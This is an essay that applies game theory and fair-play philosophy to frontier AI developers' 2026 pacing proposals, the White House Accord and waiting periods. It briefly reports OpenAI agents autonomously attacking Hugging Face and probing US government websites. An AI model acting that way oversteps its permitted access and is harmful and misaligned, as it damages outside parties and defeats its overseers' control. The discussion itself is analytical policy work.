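# Free-riding and selective compliance in AI safety agreements: what rival developers owe one another

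## Shared limits on AI development and the developer that stays out

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. A shared restriction is a limit on training, use or release that applies to several frontier developers through a pledge, a contract or a law. Examples include a promise among five companies not to train a larger model before a certain date, and a law requiring each of them to submit new models for testing before release.

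A developer that keeps a limit of this sort usually earns less while it waits and may lose its lead. Restraint means keeping the limit despite such disadvantages. A company shows no restraint by promising not to do something it never planned to do.

The benefits of restraint spread more widely than the burden. If a slower pace gives researchers time to learn why models deceive their users or break out of test environments, the findings make everyone safer, including the companies that did not slow down. Economists call such a benefit a public good because nobody can easily keep others from enjoying it, and one party's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. Public goods invite free-riding, which means benefiting from what others do without sharing the burden. Clean air is a standard example. If every factory in a valley but one has fitted filters, the owner of the last factory breathes the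 cleaner air like everyone else.

Some AI developers decline to join a proposed limit. Others might join but follow only the parts that suit them. A developer may also ask its rivals to do what it does not do itself. Whether such a developer treats the others unfairly, and who may complain, depends on which of these it has done.

### Three labs and a limit

Suppose each of three labs loses 4 if it restrains itself, and its restraint benefits every lab, including itself, by 3. The numbers stand for whatever the labs care about, such as money, reputation or the chance of avoiding a disaster that would ruin all of them. If all three restrain themselves, each gains 9 and loses 4, which leaves it with 5. If none does, each gets 0. If only one refuses, it gains 6 from the other two labs' restraint and loses nothing, while each of those two gets 6 − 4 = 2. A lab that restrains itself alone gets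 3 − 4 = −1.

| Labs that restrain | Each restraining lab gets | Each refusing lab gets | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | – | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

If *j* of the other two labs restrain, a lab gets 3*j* by refusing and 3(*j* + 1) − 4, or 3*j* − 1, by restraining. Refusing therefore gives it 1 more whether *j* is 0, 1 or 2, so it does not have to guess what the others will do. The same is true for every lab. If all three refuse, each gets 0, but if all three restrain, each gets 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

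Starting from full restraint, a developer that refuses gains 1, going from 5 to 6, while the other two lose 6 between them, each dropping from 5 to 2.

When a lab restrains itself, it gives up *c*, and each of the *n* labs, itself included, gains *b*. The trap appears whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, which here is 3 < 4 < 9. If *b* were 5, each lab would restrain itself for its own sake and nobody would need an agreement. If *c* were 10, the three labs together would lose by restraint, and a joint limit would be a mistake as far as their own interests go. Some of the disagreement among AI companies in 2026 arises because they differ on which of these situations they are in.

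A lab gains 3 from a rival's restraint whether or not it holds back too. So a lab that intends to hold back and one that intends to free-ride have the same reason to call for restraint by others, and the call alone is no evidence of which the lab intends.

The example is deliberately simple. It treats the labs as equals and leaves out the public, who have no say in what the three labs decide and could bear much of the harm from an accident.

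### Four kinds of conduct

People who accuse a developer of undermining a safety agreement may mean any of four things. Here, the developer is lab C and its rivals are labs A and B.

Suppose developers A and B propose a limit and C never joins, either because it refuses or because it does not answer. C has broken no promise. If A and B adopt the limit anyway, C benefits from their restraint and is a free-rider in the ordinary sense. If they drop the plan, C is not free-riding, because there is no restraint to benefit from.

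C may have joined the agreement and then broken it. The payoffs are the same as before, 6 for C and 2 for each of the others, but A and B now have a further complaint, because C promised to comply and they may have limited their own development in reliance on that promise.

C may comply selectively, keeping some parts of the agreement and ignoring others. For example, it might let auditors in and publish its test results but train past the agreed limit. This is harder to detect than an open breach, because C can truthfully point to the parts it keeps. How much it matters depends on which parts C drops. If an agreement has nine clauses that are easy to keep and one that is hard, a company that keeps only the nine easy ones avoids most of the burden.

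Finally, C may make an exempting demand, which is a demand that A and B keep a restriction C does not keep. The other three kinds of conduct concern what a developer does about a limit. This one also involves what it asks of others, and it can accompany any of the three. A developer that refuses a limit quietly and leaves its rivals to do as they like makes no demand.

Two other positions superficially resemble exempting demands. In a conditional offer, C says that it will stop when A and B stop. C is not keeping the limit when it makes the offer, but the rule it asks for would cover C as well. In a demand to match, C starts to restrain itself and then presses A and B to follow. The three positions differ in whether C is keeping the limit now and whether C would have to keep it if it got what it asked for. In the pure case of an exempting demand, neither is true.

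### Calls for a slower pace, July to September 2026

None of the main public positions that American frontier developers took in the second half of 2026 is a pure exempting demand. Several resemble one, and critics have treated them as such.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a short statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is the pressure represented by the −1 in the three-lab example. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that pacing would need. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or ask any rival to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,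 signed, as did Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like to see labs start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without instructions to do so. Amodei proposed three steps:

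- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

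Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once and called on governments to require the same of other companies. It did not commit to slowing down alone, the commercially costly part of the plan, but offered to do so if other developers did too. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the example, this is the difference between ending with 5 and ending with −1.

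*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the replies, which came within hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days before the essay appeared.

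Agreeing that everyone should slow down requires no sacrifice until someone actually slows down. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, made that point the same night when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, their calls would turn out to be a bid for regulatory capture, an attempt to use the law to hold competitors down. He was in effect accusing them in advance of an exempting demand. His test is too strict because it counts every conditional offer as a fraud. In the three-lab example, a lab that sincerely prefers joint restraint and would keep to it still loses by restraining alone.

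Altman accepted part of the challenge. He called the evaluator plan a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined the coordinated slowdown. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes his view that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace that safe training requires, which implies that a lab does not lose more from restraint than it gains. He said Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, and "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." Meta is therefore a refuser that never joined, but Zuckerberg did not make an exempting demand,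 because he did not ask Anthropic or OpenAI to slow down while Meta went on. He came closest when he urged companies to put most of their computing power into serving people rather than into a race towards self-improving systems, which would become an exempting demand if Meta joined that race.

Zhao signed the July statement as Meta's chief AI scientist. Two months later, the head of Meta turned down a joint slowdown. Meta broke no commitment by refusing, because an employee's signature is not a promise by the employer.

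### The White House Accord

The one agreement that the companies did conclude that autumn leaves speed alone. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and sets out the terms. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

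1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models do not break into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the faults it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
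4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and sees that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it allows for later laws. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train or how capable a model may become.

Trump called the pact "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation and sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start". Three days earlier, Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

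Zuckerberg backed the Accord at the White House, where he spoke of the several layers of auditing and control that the companies had accepted, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Meta joined this agreement about two weeks after it turned down the slowdown. This was not selective compliance, because Zuckerberg accepted the whole of one agreement and declined a separate proposal that had not yet become an agreement. The Accord's layered design does make selective compliance with the Accord itself easy, because a signatory could set up the internal team, which it controls, and keep putting off the outside auditor.

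### OpenAI's pauses and its proposal

OpenAI has halted training on its own, which the three-lab example predicts no lab will do. In late September it stopped training its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, and that it expected to have to stop again. Condon counts this as the second halt in three months. The first followed the attack on Hugging Face, and ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described it as a pause in part of the company's training.

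No pact required these halts, and OpenAI's condition for resuming in September concerned its own safeguards, not its rivals' conduct. If the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", as OpenAI later said, the halts were restraint in the full sense. But they are weaker evidence of how the company would behave under a shared limit, because a developer whose agents have just attacked someone has its own reputation and legal position to protect and may gain more than it loses by stopping. A developer is most tempted to refuse when no recent incident has made caution more valuable to it.

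On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI capabilities may exceed human ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that under the proposal the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a lab should have to show it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure, and said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They argued that rules have to be shared so that cautious labs do not fall behind, and wrote that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to never building superintelligence if doing so means giving up human control.

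This proposal, too, would bind OpenAI along with its rivals. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Until someone specifies these terms, OpenAI can neither comply with the limit nor violate it, and nobody can say whether another developer that rejects the idea has refused anything definite.

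### Fourteen days and sixty

Anthropic's latest position comes closest, on its face, to an exempting demand, because it gives two different lengths for the same kind of waiting period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new and significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wrote that Anthropic itself would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, as an experiment.

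The company had also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights (the numerical values that make it up) and improve alignment work, and that no security incident prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

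How much either step slows AI down is a separate matter from what it costs Anthropic. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran both through the group's model of AI progress. The six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates, since Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime; he thinks the model makes the figure slightly too low. A waiting period does more:

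| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up as AI progress accelerates | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because research continues with the best model already in use. Both estimates rest on one model, so they do not confirm each other. Taken at face value, they mean that Anthropic now does on its own between a quarter and a third of the minimum it thinks the law should require.

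Anthropic now waits 14 days, and it has asked for a law that would require it and its rivals to wait at least 60, starting on the same date. It has not told OpenAI or Google to wait 60 days now. Its 14-day wait is a small unilateral start, and the longer wait is a conditional offer. Anthropic would be exempting itself from what it demands of others if it sought an exception to the law, or if it kept using new models after 14 days once the others had begun to wait for 60.

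Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes on AI risk, still objects to the offer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he complains that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, unconditionally. This objection would apply equally if Anthropic had never asked anything of its rivals, so it is not about double standards. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that responsible conduct by a leading company draws others after it in a "race to the top".

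### Musk and the 2023 pause letter

A rule can be worded to cover everyone but restrict only some of them, which makes an older episode a harder case than any of those from 2026. Berkowitz writes that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Yet in March 2023 Musk signed the best-known one, an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. It asked all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. Musk was already setting up a competitor. A Nevada company filing for X.AI is dated 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared, though the press reported it only in April. Musk announced the company in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

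The letter addressed all labs, including Musk's own. xAI did not break the proposed limit, since it had no model for most of those six months, and by its own account the first Grok fell short of GPT-4. But a ceiling at the level of GPT-4 would have required a new company to give up nothing, while holding OpenAI in place as xAI hired staff and bought chips. In effect, the limit came close to exempting xAI. In the three-lab example, xAI corresponds to a lab that loses 0 by restraining itself and asks the others to give up 4 each.

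A more charitable reading is that Musk sincerely wanted a joint pause, expected it to fail, and prepared for that outcome. No leading lab announced a pause in response to the letter, and Amodei still holds that one would have made little sense then, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. The dates count against this reading but don't refute it. Musk had founded the company before anyone could answer the letter, and he had not yet announced it. But his plan to compete was already public, since the news site The Information had reported in late February 2023 that he was recruiting researchers for a rival to OpenAI.

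By the time he endorsed Amodei's essay in September 2026, SpaceXAI was training frontier models itself, so a general speed limit would constrain it too. Berkowitz reports no accompanying commitment by the company.

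## Fair play and the objection that no one consented

A developer that never agreed to a shared restriction breaks no promise by ignoring it, so if it still wrongs the developers that comply, the wrong needs another explanation. Many philosophers find one in the principle of fair play, which holds that whoever benefits from a fair cooperative scheme owes a share of its burdens. They developed the principle mainly to explain why citizens might have a duty to obey the law even if they never agreed to, and their examples mostly involve neighbours, wells and buses. A similar problem arises among AI companies when some give something up and another benefits without having agreed to do the same.

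### Mutual restrictions

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the first concise statement of the principle in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). He wrote that when people restrict their liberty by running a joint enterprise according to rules, those who have kept the rules have "a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited". Hart called this a "mutuality of restrictions" and thought it a source of duties separate from promising and consent.

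On this view, lab C owes its compliance to labs A and B, which have already held back, and not to whoever drafted or enforces the rules. Hart starts from everyone's equal right to be free. A promise can give one person control over another's freedom because the person who made it chose to give that freedom up. Pomona College's *Hart on Natural Rights Notes for March 22* explains that mutual restrictions need no such choice because they restore equal freedom. Since A and B have restricted themselves and C has not, C's compliance would make their freedom equal again.

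The American philosopher John Rawls spelled out the conditions in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964). A person has a duty to do their part in a scheme if:

- the scheme is just and benefits those who take part;
- its advantages arise only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates;
- cooperating costs each person something, or at least restricts their liberty;
- someone who stops cooperating while the others carry on still shares in the gains;
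- the person has accepted the benefits.

Hart had required only that a person benefit, but Rawls also required that the person accept the benefit, and most of the later dispute is about acceptance.

*The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons, 1979) argues that some of the other conditions are stricter than fairness requires. Suppose a community bans evening lawn-watering to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the residents watered. The ban is inefficient, but a resident who waters anyway still takes advantage of neighbours who act in good faith. The duty can therefore arise without near-universal cooperation. This matters for AI because a slowdown among most frontier developers might do some good even if one stayed out. In the three-lab example, two labs that restrain themselves end up with 2 each instead of 0. C cannot excuse itself by pointing out that the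 other two still gain without its restraint.

Simmons also rejected the condition that the whole scheme must be just. He thought that duties of fair play exist even among criminals, and that a person's duty depends on how the scheme treats that person. Someone who gets a small share of the benefits owes a small share of the burdens. A developer with a grievance about its own terms would then have a reason to do less than its rivals, but not to do nothing.

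### The free-rider's privilege

One more free-rider in a large group often makes nobody noticeably worse off, so it isn't obvious what is wrong with free-riding. Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, starts with a bus system that relies on passengers' honesty. A woman rides without a ticket. The bus would have run anyway and she takes nobody's seat, yet most people think she acts unfairly. Cullity argues that she is unfair because she gives herself a privilege while depending on everyone else to give it up. The bus runs only because other passengers pay, and she exempts herself from a payment that she knows, or ought to know, is worth making.

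The same can be said of lab C when it refuses and takes its 6. If A and B refused too, C would get 0, so its gain depends on their compliance. Because there are so few frontier developers, a refusal may also do the others real damage, but on Cullity's account they would have a complaint even if it did none.

Cullity's closest parallel to a refusing developer is a fisherman who keeps polluting a lake. Pollution from fishing boats has begun to affect the catch, and every other fisherman agrees to stop polluting and to help pay for the clean-up. He protests that he never chose to receive these benefits, never misled anyone into providing them and is only carrying on as he always has. Cullity thinks he is being unfair. A developer that keeps training at its usual pace while its rivals slow down could make almost the same protest.

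Any such view has to explain why people may turn away other unsolicited bills. In another of Cullity's examples, a man leaves his shoes outside his newly carpeted house and finds them in the morning beautifully repaired, with an invoice from some enterprising elves. He owes nothing, even if the price is fair. To separate the elves from the fishermen, Cullity proposes that a person who receives benefits from a scheme acts unfairly in refusing its demands if three conditions hold:

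1. Other people's participation leaves her better off, even after she has paid her own share.
2. It is not the case that practically everyone would be worse off if people treated all comparable demands as binding.
3. She is not raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

The elves fail on the second count. If everyone had to pay for every unrequested service that was worth its price, trade would become inefficient enough to impoverish people. Requiring everyone who lives off a lake to make a fair sacrifice to preserve it does not have this effect.

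Whether a limit on AI training resembles the lake or the shoes depends on which other demands count as comparable. A rule that companies must accept a common limit when their work endangers everyone, themselves included, could spread to other industries without much harm. But if companies had to accept whatever limit their largest rivals agreed on, the dominant firms in any industry could use the rule to hold back the rest. Cullity mentions cartels as schemes that a person can free-ride on without acting unfairly. Defenders of a slowdown therefore have to show that it is more than an arrangement among incumbents, and how they set the limit will be much of the evidence.

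Under his third condition, an objection to a scheme excuses a refusal to comply only if the refusal expresses that objection. Gangsters who cheat their partners in an extortion racket still treat them unfairly, even though the racket is wrong, because they are not cheating in protest against extortion. Similarly, a developer that refuses for commercial reasons to join a slowdown is not excused if it later discovers that the slowdown was anticompetitive.

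### Nozick's public address system

Robert Nozick, the American libertarian philosopher, thought that nobody can acquire a debt in this way without consenting to it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined that some of your 364 adult neighbours find a public address system and decide to provide entertainment. They post a list assigning every adult, including you, one day a year to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. For 138 days everyone on the list takes a turn, and you sometimes open your window to listen and laugh at the jokes. Nozick thought you would not be obliged to take your turn when your name comes up on the 139th day.

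Nozick answers that you may stay at home. Perhaps you knew all along that 364 days of other people's entertainment were not worth one of your own days, and would have preferred neither. He adds the examples of people who throw books into houses and then demand payment, and of neighbors who take turns sweeping the street. Critics of the sweeping rota need not "imagine dirt" as they walk so as not to enjoy the clean street.

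He considered repairing the principle by requiring that the benefit to each person outweigh the burden on them. But he asked why, even then, the resident who enjoys the broadcasts least should give up as much time as the enthusiasts. Simmons answers that shares can vary, so a lukewarm listener might owe an hour of broadcasting and an enthusiast a day and a half.

That does not answer Nozick's main complaint. If benefiting from a scheme is enough to create an obligation, any group can bind the people around it by starting a scheme that does them some good. Meta could raise this objection to the joint standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring, as Kitson (2026) reported in September in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*. Under Hart's principle as he worded it, if the three rivals wrote a rule and followed it, Meta would owe them obedience to a rule it had no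 part in writing, merely because the world had become a little safer for Meta too.

### Accepting a benefit and receiving it

Simmons agreed with Nozick about the loudspeakers but still thought that fair play could create duties without consent. He distinguished accepting a benefit from receiving it. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and cleverer, the man has benefited, but it would be absurd to say he accepted the benefit. To accept a benefit, a person must try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly.

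Simmons gives the example of Jones, who accepts a benefit without consenting to the scheme that provides it. The water in Jones's neighbourhood has turned yellow, and the residents vote at a meeting to dig a well. Jones votes against it, announces that he wants nothing to do with the plan and contributes nothing. Once the others have dug the well, he goes there every night to take water home. He owes his share despite refusing consent, because he went out of his way to take what the others had paid for.

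Jones could have left the water alone, so Simmons calls it a "readily available" benefit. He contrasts such benefits with "open" ones, which people cannot avoid without considerable inconvenience. Nozick's listener, for example, could avoid his only by sitting indoors with the windows shut. Someone can still accept an open benefit, but only if they understand that it comes from other people's cooperation, don't regard it as forced on them, and think it worth what they must contribute in return. Simmons concludes that few people meet these conditions for the benefits of government, and that fair play therefore explains the political duties of very few citizens, if any.

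Simmons admits that this has an awkward consequence. Willie lives in a neighbourhood where residents spend part of their weekends tidying the common land. He likes the result as much as anyone, but would rather live somewhere ugly than give up his free time to help. Most people would call Willie a free-rider. Simmons thinks they are mistaken, and compares him with a salesman who works in the neighbourhood all week and enjoys the same view, but who nobody thinks owes the residents any help with the tidying.

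Cullity replies that Simmons cannot dismiss ordinary feelings about Willie so easily, since he has only ordinary feelings to support his verdict on Jones. If some version of the principle fits both the loudspeaker case and Willie's, Simmons should favour it by his own method.

Most benefits of AI restraint are open. A developer cannot avoid benefiting from a lower risk of catastrophe, for example. Some benefits could be readily available, though. If labs A and B use a pause to build a better method for monitoring their models, and share the expense, C can decline to use the method. If C quietly obtains it and uses it in its own products, C is in the same position as Jones at the well. A developer that refuses to join a slowdown can therefore owe something for the tools developed during it, even if it owes nothing for the slowdown itself.

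Song (2023), in *Fairness, Benefits, and Voluntary Acceptance*, defends the acceptance condition against the many philosophers who have given it up. Song argues that by willingly accepting a good, a person shows that she wants it on the terms offered. A homeowner with an elaborate alarm system gains a little from her neighbours' night patrols, but she would rather do without them than spend one cold evening a month on patrol, so she owes the patrol nothing. Song adds that it is hard to say what makes something a benefit to a person without mentioning her attitude to it.

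### Meta's reasons for declining

Mark Zuckerberg describes Meta much like the homeowner with the alarm. In a post on X on 15 September, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that every lab has "the ability to take its own actions" to train its models safely. He argued that labs have an incentive to do so because people will not want to use agents that ignore what they ask, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", and because labs face significant liability if their models cause harm. He gave Meta's delay of its Muse agent as an example of such care.

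He wrote that Meta's AI division already uses independent evaluators in several areas, and he called for a greater number and variety of them. Kitson read this as tacit criticism of Anthropic, whose critics accuse it of favouring evaluators with close links to the company.

In an interview with NBC News later that month, Zuckerberg repeated that he saw no need for industrywide coordination, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). He said there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right" and "a lot of rhetoric that is filled with doom".

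These remarks contain two defences that have little to do with consent. The first is that restraint is in a lab's own interest. Suppose customers' trust and avoided lawsuits are worth 2 to any lab that holds back. The cost of restraint then falls from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 a lab gains from its own restraint, so every lab will hold back whatever the others do. Any reward above 1 has this effect. If Zuckerberg is right about the incentives, A and B make no sacrifice for C to exploit and have nothing to complain of. The second defence is that the danger is smaller than his rivals believe, in which case their restraint benefits Meta less than they suppose.

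Commercial incentives depend on what customers can see. An agent that misreads instructions or mishandles private data will lose users, and the Muse delay suggests that Meta took this seriously. But customers cannot see whether a company is using its newest model to speed up work on the next one, which is the activity that Anthropic most wants to limit. An agent can also do exactly what its user asks and harm someone else. Companies also face liability. The Express Tribune notes that Meta agreed in August to pay some $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of states that it had misled consumers about the harm its platforms might do to children and teenagers. Courts can evidently make a company pay a great deal, but they do so years after the harm, and no company can pay more than it owns.

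The employees who signed the July statement on pacing, including Meta's own chief AI scientist, saw the incentives differently. They may overestimate the pressure to keep up with rivals, but they work where they would notice it.

When Zuckerberg urged other labs to put most of their computing power into serving people, he said Meta had already committed to doing the same. If Meta keeps that commitment, it also contributes to the safety it benefits from, and the charge of free-riding is much weaker. But he gave no figure beyond a "significant majority" and named nobody who would check whether Meta keeps it.

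### Goods that no one can do without or avoid

People did not consent to receive the loudspeakers, books and swept streets in Nozick's examples, but they can also live perfectly well without them. Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, argues that the examples are persuasive because these goods are so slight. He calls such goods discretionary and contrasts them with presumptive goods, which all members of a community need for an acceptable life, whatever else they want. His examples include physical security and protection from a hostile environment. People should normally decide for themselves whether to make a sacrifice, but Klosko thinks the importance of an indispensable good outweighs this right. A person then owes a contribution if the good is worth the effort and the scheme shares benefits and burdens fairly.

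The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of a village threatened by tigers, where the villagers propose that everyone collect wood for a protective fence. A man who refuses to help and then relies on the fence for protection is hardly in the same position as someone whose neighbours played him records.

Richard Arneson's *The Principle of Fairness and Free-Rider Problems* (1982) points to a further difference. The elves could have knocked on the door and asked before they repaired the shoes, and they could have left the shoes of anyone who declined. The fence-builders cannot protect only those who ask. If nobody could possibly accept or decline a good, the fact that a particular person did not accept it proves very little. On Arneson's principle, which Cullity quotes in full, those who have paid their fair share of a cooperative scheme have a right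 that the other beneficiaries pay theirs, provided that:

- the benefit is one from which the group cannot exclude anyone, and it is worth its cost to each recipient;
- the scheme divides the burdens fairly;
- it is not feasible to win voluntary compliance by adding private rewards;
- people have voluntarily accepted the benefit, or it is of a kind that nobody can voluntarily accept.

Zuckerberg's remarks about customers and lawsuits bear on whether private rewards already give labs enough reason to be careful. If they do, Arneson's principle gives A and B no right to C's compliance, however much C gains. If they do not, C cannot excuse itself merely by saying it never asked for a safer world.

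Cullity goes further and denies that acceptance explains the unfairness even where someone does accept a benefit. He compares the woman on the bus, who takes a benefit, with the fisherman, who merely receives one, and asks whether anything about the taking makes her conduct worse. Her intention to take the ride does not, because honest passengers intend that too. Nor does an intention to ride without paying, because she would be just as unfair if she had boarded intending to buy a ticket and changed her mind when no conductor came.

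The fisherman might say that he differs from the fare evader because he would gladly let everyone else pollute too. Cullity answers that the fare evader could say the same about fares, and that this would be irrational for both of them, since he would lose his livelihood and she would lose her bus. Both still depend on other people's willingness to contribute while being unwilling to contribute themselves.

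The argument is careful, but it considers only what the two people intend and prefer, and overlooks a difference in what they can do. The woman could have walked and owed nothing, while the fisherman can avoid the debt only by leaving the lake. Someone who shares Nozick's outlook will think this difference is decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a related objection: a person who wants nothing to do with the group can complain that its members are judging him by standards that apply only among themselves. This objection is stronger for a hermit than for a frontier developer such as Meta, which sells to the same public as its rivals, hires from the same pool of researchers and would suffer from the same accident.

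Even those who think the refuser acts unfairly disagree about what follows. Hart and Arneson say that the cooperators hold a right. Cullity claims only that the fisherman is unfair, and he warns the other fishermen against forcing him to pay, because they would be taking a power they rely on everyone else to leave to the police, and would then be open to the accusation of unfairness themselves. By the same reasoning, A and B may tell C that it is treating them unfairly, but they should leave compelling it to a government.

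### Doubts about the danger and the remedy

Everyone wants to avoid an AI catastrophe, so safety from one looks like as good an example of a presumptive good as any that Klosko gives. But the villagers know that there are tigers and that fences stop them, whereas a developer may doubt that a catastrophe is likely or that the proposed limit would make it less likely.

Some invented numbers show how each doubt affects the example. Suppose each lab would lose 300 in a catastrophe. Labs A and B put its probability at 10 percent and think that each lab that holds back removes a tenth of the risk, or one percentage point. Each lab's restraint is therefore worth 3 to each of them, the benefit used in the example so far. C agrees that each lab's restraint removes a tenth of the risk but puts the probability at only 3 percent, so each lab's restraint is worth 0.9 to C. C gains 2.7 from joint restraint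 but gives up 4, which leaves it with −1.3, so it would rather that nobody held back. Suppose instead that C accepts the 10 percent but thinks that each lab's restraint removes only 3 percent of that risk. Each lab's restraint is again worth 0.9 to C, and joint restraint again leaves it with −1.3.

In both cases C still gains 1.8 from what A and B do. Like Willie, it enjoys a result to which it would not willingly contribute. On Simmons's account, C owes nothing if it sincerely holds either belief. If it agrees with A and B on the remedy, it has a duty once it puts the probability above about 4.4 percent.

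It seems odd that a company could escape a duty by being badly informed or preferring not to know. Song describes a neighbour who avoids reading the notices about the night patrol in case they oblige her to join, and another who mistakes gunshots for fireworks. Gregory Kavka proposed that people owe their share whenever their benefits actually exceed their burdens, even if they dispute the calculation. Arneson was less demanding and asked only for "some reasonable basis for skeptical beliefs". Klosko similarly counts a good as essential if there are strong, reasonable grounds for thinking that members of the community regard it as essential, or should. He allows that someone with unusual beliefs may escape the duty if nobody can show that the good benefits them enough.

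Kavka's test is hard to apply to AI because nobody yet knows what the actual benefits are. Requiring reasonable grounds is more useful, and it applies differently to the two doubts.

A developer that doubts the danger has more means of checking than almost anyone else, since it can test its own models. It also profits from its doubt. After the attack on Hugging Face, it can no longer reasonably say that AI agents stay where their makers put them. It can still say that a break-in is a long way from a disaster, and informed people disagree about how long. But it should be able to show how it reached its view. Zuckerberg's comment about doom and his statement that he is "quite optimistic" give little basis for his belief. A company that published its risk assessment and let outsiders examine it would have a far better claim to the defence.

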